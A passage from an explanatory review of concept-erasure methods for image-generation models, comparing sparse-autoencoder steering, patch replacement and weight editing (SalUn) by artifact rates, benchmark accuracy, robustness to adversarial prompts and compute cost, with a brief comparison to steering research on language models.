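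To measure the damage, they used a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, to flag images that had blank patches, near-uniform colour or ghostly silhouettes. It flagged 2 per cent of the unedited images from Stable Diffusion and 1 per cent of those from SDXL Turbo.

| Method | Values outside the normal range (%) | Images with artifacts, steering (%) | Images with artifacts, patch replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
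| SAeUron | 27.6 | 57.0 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0 | 49.8 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE | 18.8 | 43.1 | 22.5 |
| SDXL Turbo autoencoder | 83.7 | 61.0 | 8.0 |

On a subset of 150 images, 18 human annotators found artifacts in 90.7 per cent of SAEmnesia's images, while Qwen2-VL found them in 39.5 per cent. The middle column therefore probably understates the problem.

The study's accuracy figures for SAeUron are identical to those of the strongly steered rerun, so the 57 per cent probably comes from the same settings. A milder multiplier would presumably damage fewer images but remove fewer objects. The paper's formula leaves out the reconstruction error that SAeUron adds back after decoding. If the experiments left it out too, some of the damage comes from imperfect reconstruction instead of the negative multiplier.

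Avoiding the decoder doesn't prevent the damage. For G-SAE and SDXL Turbo, the researchers kept the original activations and only subtracted a multiple of the feature vector, as in the painting edits described earlier. SDXL Turbo still had the highest rate of artifacts. Such damage is hard to detect from unlearning accuracy. It also didn't show in the image-quality score in the original comparison, where SAeUron's FID of 61.43 was close to SalUn's 61.05.

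### Replacing patches instead of steering them

The features do find the right place. In example images, the positions where the concept's features fire cover the object closely, and the match gets tighter as denoising proceeds. Cassano and colleagues therefore use the features only as detectors:

1. Mark every position where at least one of the concept's features is more active than its average.
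2. Mark the neighbouring positions too.
3. Replace the vector at each marked position with the vector from a randomly chosen unmarked position in the same image.

If a horse covers 40 of the 256 positions and including neighbouring positions brings the total to 70, the method fills those 70 with vectors from the other 186, which may represent grass or sky. Every vector comes from the model's own computation on that image, so none has an extreme value. The method also has no multiplier to tune. If the features fire at every position, the method uses random noise instead.

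Artifact rates fell to between 8 and 23 per cent. In a separate study, 26 people compared pairs of images from SAEmnesia with and without replacement. Of the 927 votes that weren't ties, 885 (95.5 per cent) were for replacement. Another 256 votes were ties, and in 231 of those, about a fifth of all votes, the participants thought both images were bad.

Its effect on the benchmark varies. The SAeUron row below uses the strongly steered rerun.

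| Method | Unlearning | In-domain | Cross-domain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.29 |
| with replacement | 85.37 | 81.14 | 86.55 | 84.35 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 91.51 |
| with replacement | 91.37 | 91.92 | 97.97 | 93.45 |
| G-SAE | 78.14 | 96.14 | 95.56 | 89.94 |
| with replacement | 94.02 | 96.11 | 95.87 | 95.33 |

For SAeUron and SAEmnesia, replacement removes slightly fewer objects than steering but keeps the style much better. It also improves images of other objects. For SAeUron, their FID fell from 50.56 to 34.88, so steering must have been damaging images that didn't contain the forbidden object.

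SAeUron's features gave an unlearning accuracy of 85 per cent when the method also replaced the positions next to the marked ones, but only 49 per cent when it did not. The vectors around an object evidently contain enough information for the model to draw it again, so a heatmap that closely outlines the object misses part of the concept. Replacing marked vectors with the nearest unmarked vector also worked much worse than using a random unmarked one, probably because nearby vectors still carry traces of the object.

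The researchers describe the activations after replacement as in-distribution, which is true of each vector alone, but the arrangement of the vectors is new. Activations in SDXL Turbo also encode their position, so a vector copied from a corner into the centre may still carry signs of the corner. The in-distribution check compares the values of the copied vectors with those of all vectors in the image. The copies come from that same set, so the two distributions would match closely regardless of how the new arrangement affected the picture.

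### Cases that replacement doesn't fix

Replacement worked much better for some objects than others. With SAeUron's features, it reduced the artifact rate from 98.0 to 3.9 per cent for birds and from 74.5 to 5.9 for bears, but only from 56.9 to 52.9 for dogs, and the rate for humans stayed at 31.4. The researchers attribute this to the autoencoder detecting some objects better than others. For nudity, replacement lowered the artifact rate of the one-feature SAEmnesia edit from 98 to 39.7 per cent.

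On SDXL Turbo, the images became much cleaner, but the objects meant to be removed stayed. Unlearning accuracy was 13.92 per cent with steering and 14.41 per cent with replacement. Retain accuracy on other objects was about 86 per cent, so the average of the two measures was no better than the 50 per cent an unedited model would get.

Some of this may be due to the test, because the classifiers were trained on images from the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, and SDXL Turbo's images look different. The choice of block is a more interesting explanation. The experiment used up.0.1, whose features mostly represent colour, light and texture, so erasing a horse there would remove the look of its coat but leave the horse. Baker found that down.2.1 worked better for inserting objects, so a fair test of removal should include that block too.

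In a preliminary trial on SDXL Turbo, SAEmnesia, which uses labelled features, raised unlearning accuracy to 63.63 per cent, but its retain accuracy on other objects dropped to 45.15 per cent.

Adversarial prompts also remain a problem. The table gives the unlearning accuracy for objects before and after one such attack.

| Method | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 83.7 | 34.2 |
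| SAeUron with replacement | 84.6 | 28.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 97.6 | 57.5 |
| SAEmnesia with replacement | 91.1 | 56.2 |
| SAEParate | 94.9 | 49.7 |

Replacement doesn't help here, and with SAeUron's features it makes the result worse. Labels help more, but even the best method loses about 40 points. A different attack lowered SAEmnesia's accuracy only from 97.5 to 97.0 per cent and SAeUron's only from 82.0 to 79.5.

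Cywiński and Deja argue that the numbers for the stronger attack exaggerate SAeUron's failure. SAeUron often removes an object without putting another in its place, so the classifier has to guess, and the benchmark counts the object as recovered if the classifier happens to guess it. They found that the CLIP similarity between the images and the object's name rose only from 0.233 before the attack to 0.240 after a successful one. This suggests that the attack adds little, but 0.233 may already be high for images without the object, since random images scored only 0.12 in the caption tests on SDXL Turbo. The two scores may come from different versions of CLIP, so one can't conclude much from comparing them without looking at the images.

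### Editing the weights instead

SalUn, the strongest of the older methods on objects, changes the model's weights and needs no autoencoder. The table shows average scores on the three UnlearnCanvas tasks alongside the computing requirements listed by Cywiński and Deja and by Kim and colleagues.

| Method | Styles | Objects | Pairs | Memory (GB) | Storage (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 90.57 | 94.28 | 65.72 | 30.8 | 4.0 |
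| SAeUron | 97.85 | 82–90 | 56.93 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| SAEmnesia | 98.19 | 91.51 | 51.59 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| SAEParate | 99.05 | 95.12 | 94.52 | 3.4 | 0.2 |

For objects, SalUn beats every method that steers with features except SAEParate, which leads by less than a point. G-SAE with replacement also scores slightly higher than SalUn, at 95.33. For styles, all three feature methods beat SalUn. I would not put much weight on a one-point gap on objects, given how much SAeUron's score varied between runs. The artifact study didn't include SalUn, so we don't know how often its images contain visible damage.

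SalUn produces a new copy of the model for each removal, while one autoencoder can remove many concepts, and the user can switch each removal on or off. The autoencoder slows generation by 2 to 10 per cent, depending on the measurement. Because the original weights don't change, detaching the autoencoder restores the original model exactly. This method suits a company that runs the generator on its own servers, but it is of little use for a model that anyone can download, since a user can leave the autoencoder out.

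### The same dispute in language models

Researchers on language models similarly disagree about steering. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares sparse autoencoders with simple baselines at detecting concepts and steering the model's output. According to Cassano and colleagues, autoencoders did worse than even basic methods and far worse than prompting or fine-tuning. They also cite O'Brien and colleagues, who steered features that control refusals and found that this made the model safer but worse at unrelated tasks, whichever features they changed.

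Cassano and colleagues cite AxBench as evidence that autoencoders detect concepts well but steer badly, though by their own summary, supervised methods beat autoencoders at detection too. The diffusion results fit that summary better, because SAEmnesia and SAEParate, which add labels, locate and remove objects more reliably than SAeUron.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov reached a more favourable conclusion in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025). They distinguished features that track patterns in a language model's input from features that clearly affect its output, and found that few features do both. When they dropped the features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods.

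This matters for erasure because SAeUron's score uses only activations. It selects the features that best track the presence of a cat, but these may have little influence on whether the model draws one. A feature with little influence needs a large multiplier, which pushes the activations out of range. Choosing features by how much they change the image might allow smaller multipliers and cause less damage. If the artifacts persisted even then, the case for using features only as detectors would be much stronger.
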